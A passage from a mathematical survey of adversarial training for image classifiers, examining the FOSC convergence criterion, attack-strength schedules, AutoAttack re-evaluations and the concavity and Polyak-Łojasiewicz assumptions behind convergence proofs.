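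A bound in the other direction needs only a limit K on how fast the slope of the loss changes along straight lines in S. Let D be the greatest distance between two perturbations. Moving a fraction s of the way to the corner that maximises the linear approximation gains at least s·c − (K/2)s²D². With the best choice of s, this gives

```
τ  ≥  c² / (2KD²)      if c ≤ KD²
```

A large FOSC therefore proves that the attack stopped too early, but the bound is weak for images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, D is about 3.5, so with K = 1 a FOSC of 0.1 proves only that the gap is at least 0.0004.

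### Experiments from 2019

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD (PGD-10) with a step size of ε/4. They then attacked the test images in the same way and sorted the results into 20 groups with FOSC values from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as FOSC decreased. The groups contain different images, so the trend doesn't prove that lowering the FOSC for a given image brings it closer to its maximum loss. The trend may also cover only a minority of images, since late in training fewer than 30% of the attacked training images had a FOSC below 0.1.

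They also followed 20 images through the attack. FOSC fell towards zero for all of them, while the losses levelled off at very different heights. They count this as an advantage of FOSC, because a loss of 1.5 means little unless one knows how high the loss can go for that image. But FOSC has the same target, zero, for every image only because its formula leaves out the height of the peak.

The next experiments varied the step size and number of steps in the training attack. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks. In the last epoch, the FOSC values of these networks' attacked images were also more concentrated near zero than those for other step sizes, while the loss distributions were almost the same for all step sizes. With a step size of ε/6, which can cross the whole box in 12 steps, training with between 10 and 40 steps gave similar robustness and FOSC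 distributions. FOSC was thus a better indicator of final robustness than the loss, although the comparison involves only a handful of networks, each measured with its own training attack.

FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100. Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD finds well-converged examples easily at first and that the network overfits to them. A simpler explanation is that a network whose output hardly depends on its input has small input gradients, so FOSC is small wherever the attack stops.

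Their follow-up experiment is harder to dismiss. They replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs, and the final network was more robust. The share of attacked images with a FOSC below 0.1 late in training also rose, from under 30% to over 35%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also begins with one-step attacks, for 70 epochs, then uses PGD for at most ten more. Its reasoning is that a network early in training is vulnerable to any attack, so a weak one does as well as a strong one. That would explain why weak early attacks do no harm, but not why they improved robustness in the follow-up.

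### A schedule that tightens FOSC

On the strength of these results, Wang and colleagues let the attack stop early at the start of training and demanded more of it later. After each PGD step, the attack on an image stops if its FOSC is no greater than a tolerance c_t, which depends on the epoch t:

```
c_t = max( c_max − t·c_max/T′ , 0 )
```

For CIFAR-10 they used c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100 out of 120 epochs. The tolerance is 0.25 at epoch 50 and zero from epoch 100 on, so almost every image then gets all ten steps, as in ordinary PGD training. (The printed pseudocode has the comparison the wrong way round, but the text gives this rule.)

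The main competing method, *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018), begins with clean images and strengthens the attack whenever accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten epochs. It measures strength by the number of PGD steps. Wang and colleagues object that extra steps can overshoot, and they found that attacks with the same number of steps had a wide range of FOSC values.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. C&W is a 30-step PGD attack on a loss from Carlini and Wagner that compares the score of the correct class with the highest wrong-class score.

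| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight-layer, standard | 66.31 | 48.65 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| eight-layer, curriculum | 72.40 | 50.47 | 40.12 | 35.77 |
| eight-layer, FOSC schedule | 72.17 | 52.81 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| wide, standard | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| wide, curriculum | 77.43 | 57.17 | 46.06 | 42.28 |
| wide, FOSC schedule | 85.03 | 63.53 | 48.70 | 47.27 |

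The FOSC schedule beats standard training on every attack, but its lead shrinks as the attacks get stronger. On the wide network the lead is 7.4 points against FGSM, 2.9 against PGD-20 and 0.5 against C&W. On the small network it is 4.2, 2.4 and 0.9 points. On MNIST, accuracy against PGD-20 rises only from 90.62% to 91.27%.

Wang and colleagues also cite results under attacks transferred from another network. The small CIFAR-10 network kept about 72% accuracy with the schedule and 66% without it, almost the same as its clean accuracies of 72.17% and 66.31%. The transferred attacks had almost no effect, so the comparison reflects clean accuracy rather than robustness.

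### Later and stronger attacks

A year later, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and used it to re-test dozens of published defences. The measured accuracies were about 2 to 40 points lower than published. None of the works discussed here reports an AutoAttack result for networks trained with the FOSC schedule, but there are results for a closely related method.

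That relative is Friendly Adversarial Training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020). It stops the PGD attack on an image within a few steps of the first misclassification, and raises the number of extra steps during training. The paper claims higher robustness than the FOSC schedule. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, treat both methods as versions of one trick, stopping the attack early, and tested the friendly version because it is simpler. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three schedules for the extra steps:

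| Accuracy (%) | Standard PGD training | With early-stopped attacks |
|---|---|---|
| clean images | 82.52 | 85.67 to 86.56 |
| PGD-10 | 53.58 | 52.65 to 53.22 |
| AutoAttack | 48.51 | 45.96 to 46.60 |

Under PGD-10, the three or four extra points of clean accuracy come with almost no loss of robustness, but under AutoAttack the loss is about two points. For a wider network, *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) lists AutoAttack accuracies of 43.05% for friendly training, 46.26% for standard training and 51.75% for TRADES. The friendly figure comes from another paper, so the training settings may differ. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) suggests that methods that adjust the attack strength for each image may tailor the training examples to PGD, leaving them too weak to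 protect against stronger attacks.

The FOSC schedule may lose less because it returns to full-strength attacks for the last 20 epochs, but its shrinking lead in the 2019 table suggests that it also loses some.

The lead is also small compared with the effect of ordinary training settings. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, can change robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Both methods had the same settings on the small network, but the standard row for the wide one repeats the figures that Mądry and colleagues had published for their own network, so differences in training could account for part of the 2.9 points. Pang and colleagues also tried weakening the attacker by raising ε from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs. AutoAttack accuracy was between 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% without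 the warm-up.

### Poor attacks with a FOSC of zero

The formula for FOSC contains only the slope at one point, so it is zero wherever the slope vanishes. The function with two peaks from the discussion of smoothness, f(θ, δ) = θδ − (δ² − 1)² with δ in [−2, 2], has three such points when θ = 0.5:

| δ | Kind of point | Loss | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.06 | global maximum | 0.51 | 0 |
| −0.93 | lower local maximum | −0.48 | 0 |
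| −0.13 | local minimum | −1.03 | 0 |

With more than one pixel, an attack can also stop at a saddle point. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes an idealised PGD attack that follows the gradient continuously and stops at saddle points as well as local maxima. It also gives a modified version that does not get stuck at saddles. Minima and saddles matter little for an attack with a random start, because climbing leads away from a minimum and almost no starting point leads to a saddle. Poor local maxima are the serious problem, because climbing ends there.

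#### Saturated losses

FOSC can also be tiny at a clean input, before the attack has changed it. In logistic regression, for example, the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), where the margin y·w·x is positive when the classifier is right. The norm of the input gradient is 1/(1 + exp(margin)) times the norm of w, and at a margin of 20 this factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 30. The worst perturbation lowers the margin from 20 to −10, which gives a loss of 10 and a wrong label. At the clean input, FOSC is 30 × 2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. FGSM is exact for logistic regression, so it would find the worst perturbation in one step. With the FOSC schedule, PGD would take one step of ε/4 from the clean input, lower the margin to 12.5 and stop, because FOSC would then be about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The tolerance is still 0.005 at epoch 99, so this would happen at every epoch before the hundredth.

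A network trained against strong attacks rarely has such large margins. But some defences flatten the loss around each input without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. These defences lower FOSC for the same reason.

#### The scale of the loss

Doubling the loss doubles FOSC but doesn't change the best perturbation. Multiplying a network's scores by a positive constant changes none of its decisions, but it can change FOSC by a large factor. For the logistic classifier at a margin of 1, the factor in front of the weights is 0.27. If all scores are ten times larger, the margin is 10 and the factor is 10 × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 600 times smaller. A tolerance such as 0.5 therefore has no fixed meaning across networks, or across epochs of the same run if the scores grow during training.

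Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ would remove this dependence. The ratio lies between 0 and 2, and it is 1 at a clean input no matter how saturated the loss is. In the two-pixel example it is 0.15/0.4 = 0.375. In the saturated example it is still 0.75 when the schedule stops the attack. But like FOSC, the ratio is zero at a poor local maximum on a corner of the box.

### A training run with FOSC at zero throughout

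In the previous section's example from Ostrovskii and colleagues, f(θ, δ) = θδ − δ³/3 with δ in [−2, 2], training against an attack that stops at the local peak δ = √θ drives θ from 1 down to 0. The slope in δ is θ − δ², which is zero at that peak, so FOSC is zero at every update. The true worst perturbation is δ = −2 whenever θ is below 1, with a loss of 8/3 − 2θ:

| θ | Perturbation found | Loss found | True worst loss |
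|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.341 | 1.387 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 2.167 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 2.587 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.667 |

Each update lowers √θ by about half the step size, so the collapse takes about 200 updates with η = 0.01. The recorded training loss falls throughout. If the weight is restricted to values between 0 and 4, a range that Ostrovskii and colleagues also consider, training settles at θ = 0 and δ = 0. Changing either the weight or the perturbation alone then gives no first-order improvement in its own objective, so this point is a first-order Nash equilibrium. It is the only one in this problem, and it is the worst point of the run. Ostrovskii and colleagues conclude that one should aim for a minimum of φ rather than an equilibrium.

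Random starts strongly affect where training settles. When θ is between 0 and 1, the attack moves to δ = −2 from a start below −√θ and to √θ from any other start. With one uniformly random start per update, the average weight gradient is (θ + 4√θ − 4)/4. This is zero at θ ≈ 0.69, so training hovers there, with a robust loss of about 1.29. If each update instead uses the stronger attack from two random starts, the average gradient is negative everywhere below θ = 1 and positive just above it, so training settles near the true minimum. FOSC is zero in all these runs.

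### The argument from a smaller perturbation set

In their appendix, Mądry and colleagues address the objection that PGD finds only local maxima. They reply that a local maximum is a global maximum over some smaller set S′ inside S. Danskin's theorem then applies to S′, so they conclude that a step against the gradient is a descent step for the maximum loss over S′. If the perturbation fools the network, the step lowers the loss at that adversarial example and makes progress towards a robust model.

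The faulty corollary about descent directions affects this argument too, but one can avoid it by making S′ so small that the maximiser is unique. However, every perturbation, including random noise, is the unique maximiser over the set that contains only itself. The argument then proves only that a small gradient step lowers the loss at the input where one computed the gradient, which is true of any differentiable loss.

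In the example from Ostrovskii and colleagues, the largest interval on which √θ is the maximum runs from −2√θ to 2. This interval is the whole perturbation set at θ = 1, but it shrinks to [−1, 2] at θ = 0.25 and to [0, 2] at θ = 0. Each update lowers the worst loss over the current interval, while the perturbations outside it become increasingly harmful.

The set S′ also changes from one update to the next. A convergence proof adds up the decreases of a single function, as the previous section did with the Moreau envelope. If S′ changes with the weights and the random start, each update lowers a different function, and the proof can't add the decreases together. Haldar and Song divide the input space into regions according to where their idealised attack ends. Such a region is a natural choice for S′ because the loss never falls along the attack's path, so the endpoint has the highest loss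 in its region.

For the function with two peaks at θ = 0.5, the border between their regions lies at −0.13. An attack from a uniformly random start climbs to the higher peak 53% of the time and to the lower one 47%. The weight gradients at these peaks are 1.06 and −0.93, so 47% of the updates lower the loss in the lower peak's region but raise φ. The average gradient is 0.13, while the slope of φ is 1.06, so training drifts towards the minimum at θ = 0 about eight times more slowly than with a perfect attack.

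The reply from Mądry and colleagues is convincing only if the maximum over S′ is nearly as high as the maximum over S. Their evidence for this is that the losses varied little across many restarts, which they measured rather than derived from Danskin's theorem.

### Restarts and stronger attacks

A stronger attack can reveal a gap that FOSC misses, but more steps from the same start often reveal little. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a 100-step attack lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator, Marius Mosbach, then ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. This further drop of 4.3 points is well outside the standard error of about 1.6 points for his 1,000 test images.

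Accuracy also levels off as restarts are added, sometimes above what a stronger attack would give. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack stopped falling as restarts rose to 1,000 but remained higher than under AutoAttack. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a wide CIFAR-10 network trained with a one-step method had 51.31% accuracy against 50-step PGD but 42.43% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack is stronger partly because it combines attacks of different kinds. Even an attack that perfectly maximizes cross-entropy, with a FOSC of zero, can miss a perturbation that flips the label.

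AutoAttack seems close to the limit of current attacks. On a range of networks, the adaptive attack in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) found accuracies only 0.04 to 0.22 percentage points lower than AutoAttack did. For one network with a published robust accuracy of 57.23%, AutoAttack found 34.22% and the adaptive attack 34.00%. This agreement is reassuring, but the attacks all search from local information or by trial and error, so they may miss the same peaks of the loss.

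These tests count flipped labels, but the convergence bound is stated in terms of the loss. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the training attack reached a loss of 0.4 on an image and a stronger attack flips its label, the training attack's value gap on that image is at least 0.29.

Researchers can also compare attacks during training. *Overfitting or Underfitting?* (2020) estimates how far the training attack falls short by running a stronger attack on the same weights. The gap between the two attacks opened at about the time robustness on test images began to drop, and the paper infers that the gap caused the drop. The timing alone is weak evidence of causation, and Robey and colleagues attribute the drop to the use of cross-entropy instead.

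An attack with 1,000 starts of 100 steps needs 100,000 input gradients per image, which limits how often one can run it. FOSC needs only one, so it is useful for detecting poorly converged attacks during training. A high value, relative to ε‖g‖₁, shows that the attack needs more steps or a different step size. A low value does not show that the attack has solved the inner problem, and the only way to check is to run a stronger attack.

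### Certified upper bounds

Verification methods compute an upper bound on φ, which attacks cannot provide. They maximize the loss over a larger set that contains every output the network can produce and is easier to search. This maximum is at least the true maximum, so subtracting the loss that the attack found gives an upper bound on the value gap.

The larger set usually includes outputs that no perturbation can produce, which makes the bound loose. Consider the loss max(δ, 0) + max(−δ, 0), a sum of two ReLU units that equals |δ|, with δ between −1 and 1. Its true maximum is 1, and an attack that ends at δ = 1 or δ = −1 finds it. A simple bound treats the units separately. Each can reach 1, so the bound is 2, although the two units are never active together. The certificate therefore proves only that the attack's gap is at most 1, when it is actually zero. In a deep network, this looseness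 builds up from layer to layer.

Some methods train the network so that its bound is low, which gives a guarantee. Pang and colleagues noted in 2020 that such provably robust networks did not match the robustness that adversarial training achieved under attack. Randomised smoothing, which they also mention, certifies the majority vote of a classifier over many noisy copies of the input, so it bounds the errors of the smoothed classifier, not the robust loss of the original network.

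For a small ReLU network, φ can be computed exactly. For each on-off pattern of the units, the cross-entropy is highest at a corner of the region where that pattern holds, so it is enough to check the corners for every pattern. The two-unit example has only two patterns to check. But a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which makes this infeasible for the networks in the experiments above.

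## Under what assumptions does an approximate attack suffice?

Training against nearly optimal attacks reaches a nearly stationary point, up to a floor of 4ℓτ, where τ is the gap between the loss the attack reaches and the global maximum. Attacks use only local gradients, which can't bound τ on their own. For example, FOSC, the first-order gain still available to the attack, can be zero at a poor local maximum. A guarantee for real attacks therefore needs an assumption about the loss that lets local information bound τ.

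Hardness results by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, summarised by Ostrovskii and colleagues, suggest that every proof needs such an assumption. The results cover min-max problems where θ and δ are each lists of d numbers between 0 and 1. The loss lies between −B and B, its slope is at most G, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most L.

With L = d, G = √d and B = 1, it is FNP-complete to find a point where the full gradient, in θ and δ together, has norm at most 1/24, or to establish that no such point exists. The task is therefore as hard as any search problem whose solutions are easy to check. But adversarial training does not need such a point, because a worst-case perturbation often lies on the boundary of its allowed set, where the gradient in δ is not zero.

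The other result is about local Nash equilibria, where changing either θ or δ alone by a distance of at most r improves its objective by at most e. If r is at most √(2e/L), the curvature of the loss contributes at most e to any such improvement, and an equilibrium always exists. But once r reaches √(e/L), finding one is PPAD-hard, which means at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. With L = 1 and e = 0.01, an equilibrium exists for every r up to 0.141, but finding one is hard in general from r = 0.1. In the hardness proof, L, G, B, 1/e and 1/r may grow at most polynomially with d.

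It also ties the two players together, since two entries of δ must stay within r of the matching entries of θ. Adversarial training has no such tie, because the perturbation set does not depend on the weights. Ostrovskii and colleagues mention a more recent hardness result without this tie. These results all concern the hardest functions of a given size, so the losses of trained networks may be easier, but a proof for them has to identify why.

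### Strong concavity in the input

The strongest common assumption is that the loss curves downwards in δ everywhere in the perturbation set, at a rate of at least μ in every direction:

```
f(θ, δ′)  ≤  f(θ, δ) + ∇δ f(θ, δ)·(δ′ − δ) − (μ/2)‖δ′ − δ‖²
```

A function with this property has a single peak, and FOSC shows how far away it is. Let δ* be the maximiser, δ̂ the perturbation that the attack returns, c its FOSC and d the distance between the two. Apply the inequality once in each direction:

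```
f(θ, δ*)  ≤  f(θ, δ̂) + c − (μ/2)d²
f(θ, δ̂)  ≤  f(θ, δ*)     − (μ/2)d²
```

The upper line holds because no allowed move from δ̂ increases the loss by more than c to first order, and the lower line holds because no allowed move from δ* increases it at all to first order. Adding the two lines gives μd² ≤ c, so d² ≤ c/μ. The constant is the best possible because, for the loss −(μ/2)(δ + ε)² on [−ε, ε], the maximiser is −ε and an attack that stops a distance d from it has a FOSC of exactly μd².

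If the weight gradient changes by at most Lθx times the change in δ, the gradient at δ̂ differs from the gradient at the exact maximiser by at most Lθx·√(c/μ). μ-strong concavity also makes the maximiser vary continuously with the weights, even when the perturbation set is a box, so the robust loss is smooth with constant L = Lθθ + LθxLxθ/μ, where Lxθ bounds how fast the input gradient changes with the weights.

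These two facts give the theorem in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*. Let Δ be the initial robust loss minus its minimum, and let σ² bound the variance of the gradient over batches. Suppose that every attack reaches a FOSC of at most c. With a learning rate of √(Δ/(TLσ²)) and at least ΔL/σ² updates,

```
average of ‖∇φ(θₜ)‖²  ≤  4σ·√(LΔ/T) + 2·Lθx²·c/μ
```

The quadratic example from the first section, ½(θ − 1)² + θδ − ½δ², satisfies the assumption with μ = Lθx = 1. With one attack step of size ½, training settles at θ = 2/3, where the attack returns δ = 1/3. FOSC is 0.22 there, so the floor is 0.44. The squared slope of φ is 0.11, a quarter of the floor.

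An earlier version of the proof contained an error. The acknowledgements of the corrected version thank Jiaojiao Fan for pointing it out but do not describe it. The corrected argument is sound apart from misprints, such as a gradient with respect to the weights where the FOSC bound requires the gradient with respect to the input.

The theorem assumes that the attack succeeds. In the FOSC schedule, the attack stops after ten steps even if FOSC is still above the tolerance. Wang and colleagues report that, late in training with this schedule, just over 40% of the attacked training images had a FOSC near zero. The value of c that holds for every image could therefore be far above the tolerance.

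Most of the guarantee also holds under weaker conditions. If the loss is concave but not strongly concave in δ, the value gap is still at most c, so the general theorem for nearly optimal attacks applies with a floor of 4ℓc. Strong concavity also makes φ differentiable, so the gradient of φ itself becomes small, not just the gradient of its Moreau envelope (a smoothed version of φ).

#### Why networks violate it

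Wang and colleagues describe the inner problem as typically nonconcave in their introduction, but they assume strong concavity in their analysis. A strongly concave loss has only one local maximum, and Mądry and colleagues found many on each image, which contradicts the assumption.

For ReLU networks with cross-entropy, the strong concavity assumption fails whatever the weights are, because the loss is convex in δ wherever no unit switches on or off. Its second derivative along a straight line is the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of the rates at which the class scores change. Strong concavity requires this second derivative to be −μ or lower, but a variance is never negative.

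Smooth activation functions can bend the loss downwards in some directions, but a single flat direction rules out strong concavity. The robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues has many flat directions, since small changes to dark pixels do not reach its first layer.

Logistic regression fails the test too, although FGSM solves its inner problem exactly. Strong concavity is therefore not necessary for an easy attack.

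#### Later proofs with the same assumption

Other convergence proofs also use this assumption. *Amata* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2020) saves computation by starting training with few, large attack steps and moving to many small ones. Its proof largely follows that of Wang and colleagues and has a floor of 5Lθx²d².

The proof takes d to be the distance between the attacked input and the maximiser, as defined in the appendix. The main text instead defines d as the largest distance between the attacked and the original input, which cannot be right. An attack that returned the original input would then have d = 0, and the theorem would imply that ordinary training reaches stationary points of the robust loss. The theorem does not depend on the schedule of attack steps, so it does not favour the proposed schedule over any other.

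A toy problem from the same paper shows what strong concavity would offer if it held. The clean input is 0, the perturbation has no limit, and

```
f(θ, δ) = ½θ² − (δ − θ)² / (θ² + 1)
```

The maximiser is δ = θ, so the robust loss is ½θ², with its minimum at θ = 0. Let the attack start at 0 and take K plain gradient steps of size 0.1. Training from a positive weight, with a small learning rate, then settles at these points:

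| Attack steps K | Where θ settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0 |

Near θ = 0, each attack step cuts the remaining distance to the maximiser by a fifth, and training moves towards zero once the attack has covered more than half of the distance. Four steps are enough, since they cover 59% of it. Training converges to the exact solution here only because the clean input is the maximiser at θ = 0. In general, it settles slightly away from the exact solution, by an amount that shrinks geometrically with the number of attack steps K.

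Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, spread large batches over many machines. They claim convergence to stationary points at a rate of 1/√T "in general non-convex settings", but "non-convex" refers only to the weights, because they too assume strong concavity in δ. They say that this assumption makes the analysis tractable, and that adding a strongly convex regulariser around the clean input could justify it. But the training losses they list, cross-entropy and the TRADES penalty, contain no such term, and adding one would change the problem.

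### A penalty in place of a hard limit

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) did change it. They replaced the hard limit on the perturbation by a charge for its size:

```
φ_γ(θ) = max over all δ of [ f(θ, δ) − (γ/2)‖δ‖² ]
```

If the input gradient of f changes at a rate of at most Lδδ, the loss curves upwards by at most Lδδ in any direction. The penalty curves downwards by γ in every direction, so when γ exceeds Lδδ, the penalized loss is strongly concave with μ = γ − Lδδ, even if the original loss is not concave. Plain gradient ascent then converges quickly to the single maximum.

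Wang and colleagues modelled their proof on this work, and the same steps apply here. If the attack comes within h of the maximum of the bracket, it is within √(2h/μ) of the maximiser, which gives

```
average of ‖∇φ_γ(θₜ)‖²  ≤  4σ·√(LΔ/T) + 4·Lθx²·h/(γ − Lδδ)
```

The first term shrinks like 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex loss.

A low φ_γ also bounds the loss when perturbations are restricted to a fixed radius r. The penalty on any such perturbation is at most (γ/2)r², so the worst loss within that radius is at most φ_γ(θ) + (γ/2)r². This holds for every r, but the extra term grows with the square of the radius, so the bound soon becomes useless as r increases.

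The penalised attack also explores only a small neighbourhood of the clean input. At its maximiser, the input gradient equals γδ, and it can exceed the gradient at the clean input by at most Lδδ‖δ‖. The length of the perturbation is therefore at most

```
‖∇δ f(θ, 0)‖ / (γ − Lδδ)
```

Larger perturbations require a γ close to Lδδ. Both the floor and the smoothness constant L have γ − Lδδ in the denominator, so the guarantee weakens as the perturbations grow.

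The penalty can make the attack easier to solve but move its solution far from the true worst perturbation. For example, the function f(θ, δ) = θδ − (δ² − 1)² has two peaks in δ at θ = 0.5. Its second derivative in δ is at most 4, so γ = 5 makes the penalised problem strongly concave, which removes both peaks and leaves one maximiser. At θ = 0.5, that maximiser is δ = 0.34, where the loss is −0.61, while the true worst perturbation is δ = 1.06, where the loss is 0.51.

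For ReLU networks, no finite penalty weight γ guarantees a unique worst-case perturbation. For example, two ReLU units can compute the loss |δ|, and subtracting the penalty (γ/2)δ² leaves two equal maxima, at δ = 1/γ and δ = −1/γ, for every γ > 0. The result therefore requires smooth activations.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption of strong concavity by citing the link between robust and distributionally robust optimisation. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions close to the training data. Relaxing that closeness limit adds a penalty, which makes the attack problem strongly concave for a large γ. This does not establish strong concavity in the box with ε = 8/255, where the attack uses the original loss without a penalty.

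### Polyak-Łojasiewicz conditions

Concavity excludes every upward bend in the loss, but an attack needs only a slope that does not vanish too early. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition states this requirement:

```
½‖∇δ f(θ, δ)‖²  ≥  μ · ( φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) )
```

The gap must be zero wherever the slope is zero, so every stationary point of the inner problem is a global maximum. There can be more than one maximiser, and the loss need not be concave. For example, −δ² − 3sin²δ satisfies the condition even though it curves upwards around δ = π/2. Its slope is zero only at its maximum, δ = 0.

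A gradient step of size 1/Lδδ raises the loss by at least ‖∇δ f‖²/(2Lδδ). Under the PL condition, this is at least a fraction μ/Lδδ of the remaining gap. After K steps,

```
τ  ≤  (1 − μ/Lδδ)^K · (initial gap)
```

If Lδδ is ten times μ, 44 attack steps cut the gap to 1% of its initial value. The number of attack steps, K, can be fixed in advance, and the floor of 4ℓτ then shrinks geometrically as K increases.

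Nouiehed and colleagues (2019) used the PL condition for min-max problems that are nonconvex in the weights. They showed that taking several ascent steps per descent step reaches an approximate first-order equilibrium of accuracy a within about 1/a² gradient computations, up to logarithmic factors. Such an equilibrium is meaningful for training because, under the PL condition, a stationary attack is also globally optimal. The condition also ensures that the robust loss has a gradient everywhere, even where several attacks attain the maximum.

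This form of the condition suits an attack without a hard limit on the perturbation. A maximiser on the edge of a box usually has a large gradient, but so can an attack stuck on the wrong edge, so the gradient norm no longer measures the gap to the maximum. A version for boxes has to replace the gradient norm with something like FOSC.

Saturated losses are a second problem. In the logistic example with a clean margin of 20 and a worst-case loss of 10, the input gradient at the clean input is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the norm of the weights. The condition therefore holds there only if μ is below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times the squared norm, which makes the bound on the number of steps extremely large, even though a single FGSM step is enough.

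Trained networks come close to the condition if their local maxima have similar heights. Mądry and colleagues found losses in a narrow band across restarts, roughly as the condition implies. But restarts still lowered the accuracy of their MNIST network, so the heights are not equal. If every point where the attack can stop lies within τ₀ of the maximum, the floor is 4ℓτ₀ no matter how many steps the attack takes.

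### A reflected loss for two-layer networks

The saturation problem has a simple remedy for two classes. For a network with a label y of +1 or −1, let z be y times the score, so that z is positive when the network is right. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023), keep cross-entropy for updating the weights but give the attack a reflected version:

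```
cross-entropy:   log(1 + exp(−z))  = − log( probability of the right class )
reflected loss: −log(1 + exp(z))   =   log( probability of the wrong class )
```

Cross-entropy and the reflected loss both increase as z falls, so with two classes they have the same worst perturbation. But at z = 20, the slope of cross-entropy is almost 0, while the slope of the reflected loss is almost 1 in magnitude. The reflected loss flattens only after the attack has succeeded.

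The effect is large on networks without adversarial training. Mianjy and Arora trained a two-layer network to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and attacked it with PGD in an ℓ2 ball of radius 2. The test error was 0.3% when the attack used cross-entropy and 25.6% when it used the reflected loss.

#### The guarantee for the attack

Their theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of m leaky ReLU units, which output u for a positive input u and s·u for a negative one, with s between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden weights W, while the output weights stay fixed at random signs times 1/√m. The perturbation set is an ℓ2 ball of radius ε.

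Assume that some allowed perturbation δ* pushes z down to −β‖W‖ or lower, where β is at least 2ε(1 − s). PGD starts at the clean input and takes K plain gradient steps of size 1/‖W‖² or less. With the largest such step, the perturbation δ̂ that it returns satisfies

```
P(wrong class at δ*)  ≤  2·P(wrong class at δ̂) + 4ε²‖W‖²/K
```

The wrong class has a probability above one half at δ*. With enough steps, the theorem therefore guarantees it a probability of about one quarter at δ̂. That is enough to prove convergence, but it does not guarantee that the attack flips the label.

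#### The guarantee for training

For the weights, Mianjy and Arora assume that a linear classifier could separate the data. Every input has a length of at most R, and along some direction the two classes lie at least b from the dividing plane, where b exceeds ε. Training uses one new example per update and a learning rate of at most 1/(R + ε)². Let ω bound the norm of the initial weights and let e be a target error. Then at most

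```
64·(R + ε)²·(1 + ω·b·s·e) / ( (b − ε)²·s²·e² )   updates
```

are enough to pass through weights whose β-robust error is at most 2e in expectation, if each attack takes at least 8ε²‖W‖²/e steps. The β-robust error is the share of inputs that some allowed perturbation pushes below −β‖W‖. With R = 1, b = 0.2, ε = 0.1, s = 0.9, e = 0.1 and small initial weights, the limit is about 960,000 updates. Since ‖W‖ can grow during training, the worst-case total cost scales as 1/((b − ε)⁴e⁵).

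The theorem holds for any width and any bounded starting weights. Earlier results for nonlinear networks, by Gao and colleagues (2019) and by Yi Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), require very wide networks with particular starting weights. According to Mianjy and Arora, these results guarantee a low training loss against whatever attack training uses but do not analyse whether that attack converges. Part of the newer proof likewise shows that the loss at the attacked inputs becomes small for any attack that stays within the ball. The attack's quality matters only for concluding that the true worst-case loss is also small.

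#### What the threshold β excludes

When s is at most ½, the condition on β leaves the theorem with no robustness guarantee for inputs that the network classifies correctly without an attack. Moving an input by at most ε changes the network's score by at most ε‖W‖, because a leaky ReLU never amplifies its input. An attack therefore cannot push z below −ε‖W‖ for an input that the network classifies correctly (z > 0). For these values of s, the smallest permitted β is at least ε, so the β-robust error counts only inputs that the network already gets wrong without an attack. A common choice of s is 0.01.

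Mianjy and Arora add a corollary for arbitrarily small β. They shrink the output weights, which shrinks the scores in the same proportion, so the same inputs count as before.

The result is more informative when s is close to 1. With s = 0.9, β is 0.2ε, and the guarantee covers attacks on correctly classified inputs with z up to 0.8ε‖W‖. With s = 1, the network is linear and β can be zero, so the guarantee covers the ordinary robust error. But linear models do not need PGD, because the worst perturbation has an exact formula.

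With more than two classes, the attack also has to choose a wrong class. Mianjy and Arora pick the one with the highest score and show that this can fail. For example, with scores (2x₁, x₁, 10x₂) at the input (1, 0) and ε = 0.3, the second class is the runner-up but can never overtake the first, whereas the third does so at (1, 0.3). On CIFAR-10, with 16 attack steps and ε = 8/255, training with the reflected loss gave 48.8% robust accuracy, compared with 48.9% for cross-entropy. Saturation therefore does not seem to limit attacks on networks during adversarial training.

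### Small perturbation sets

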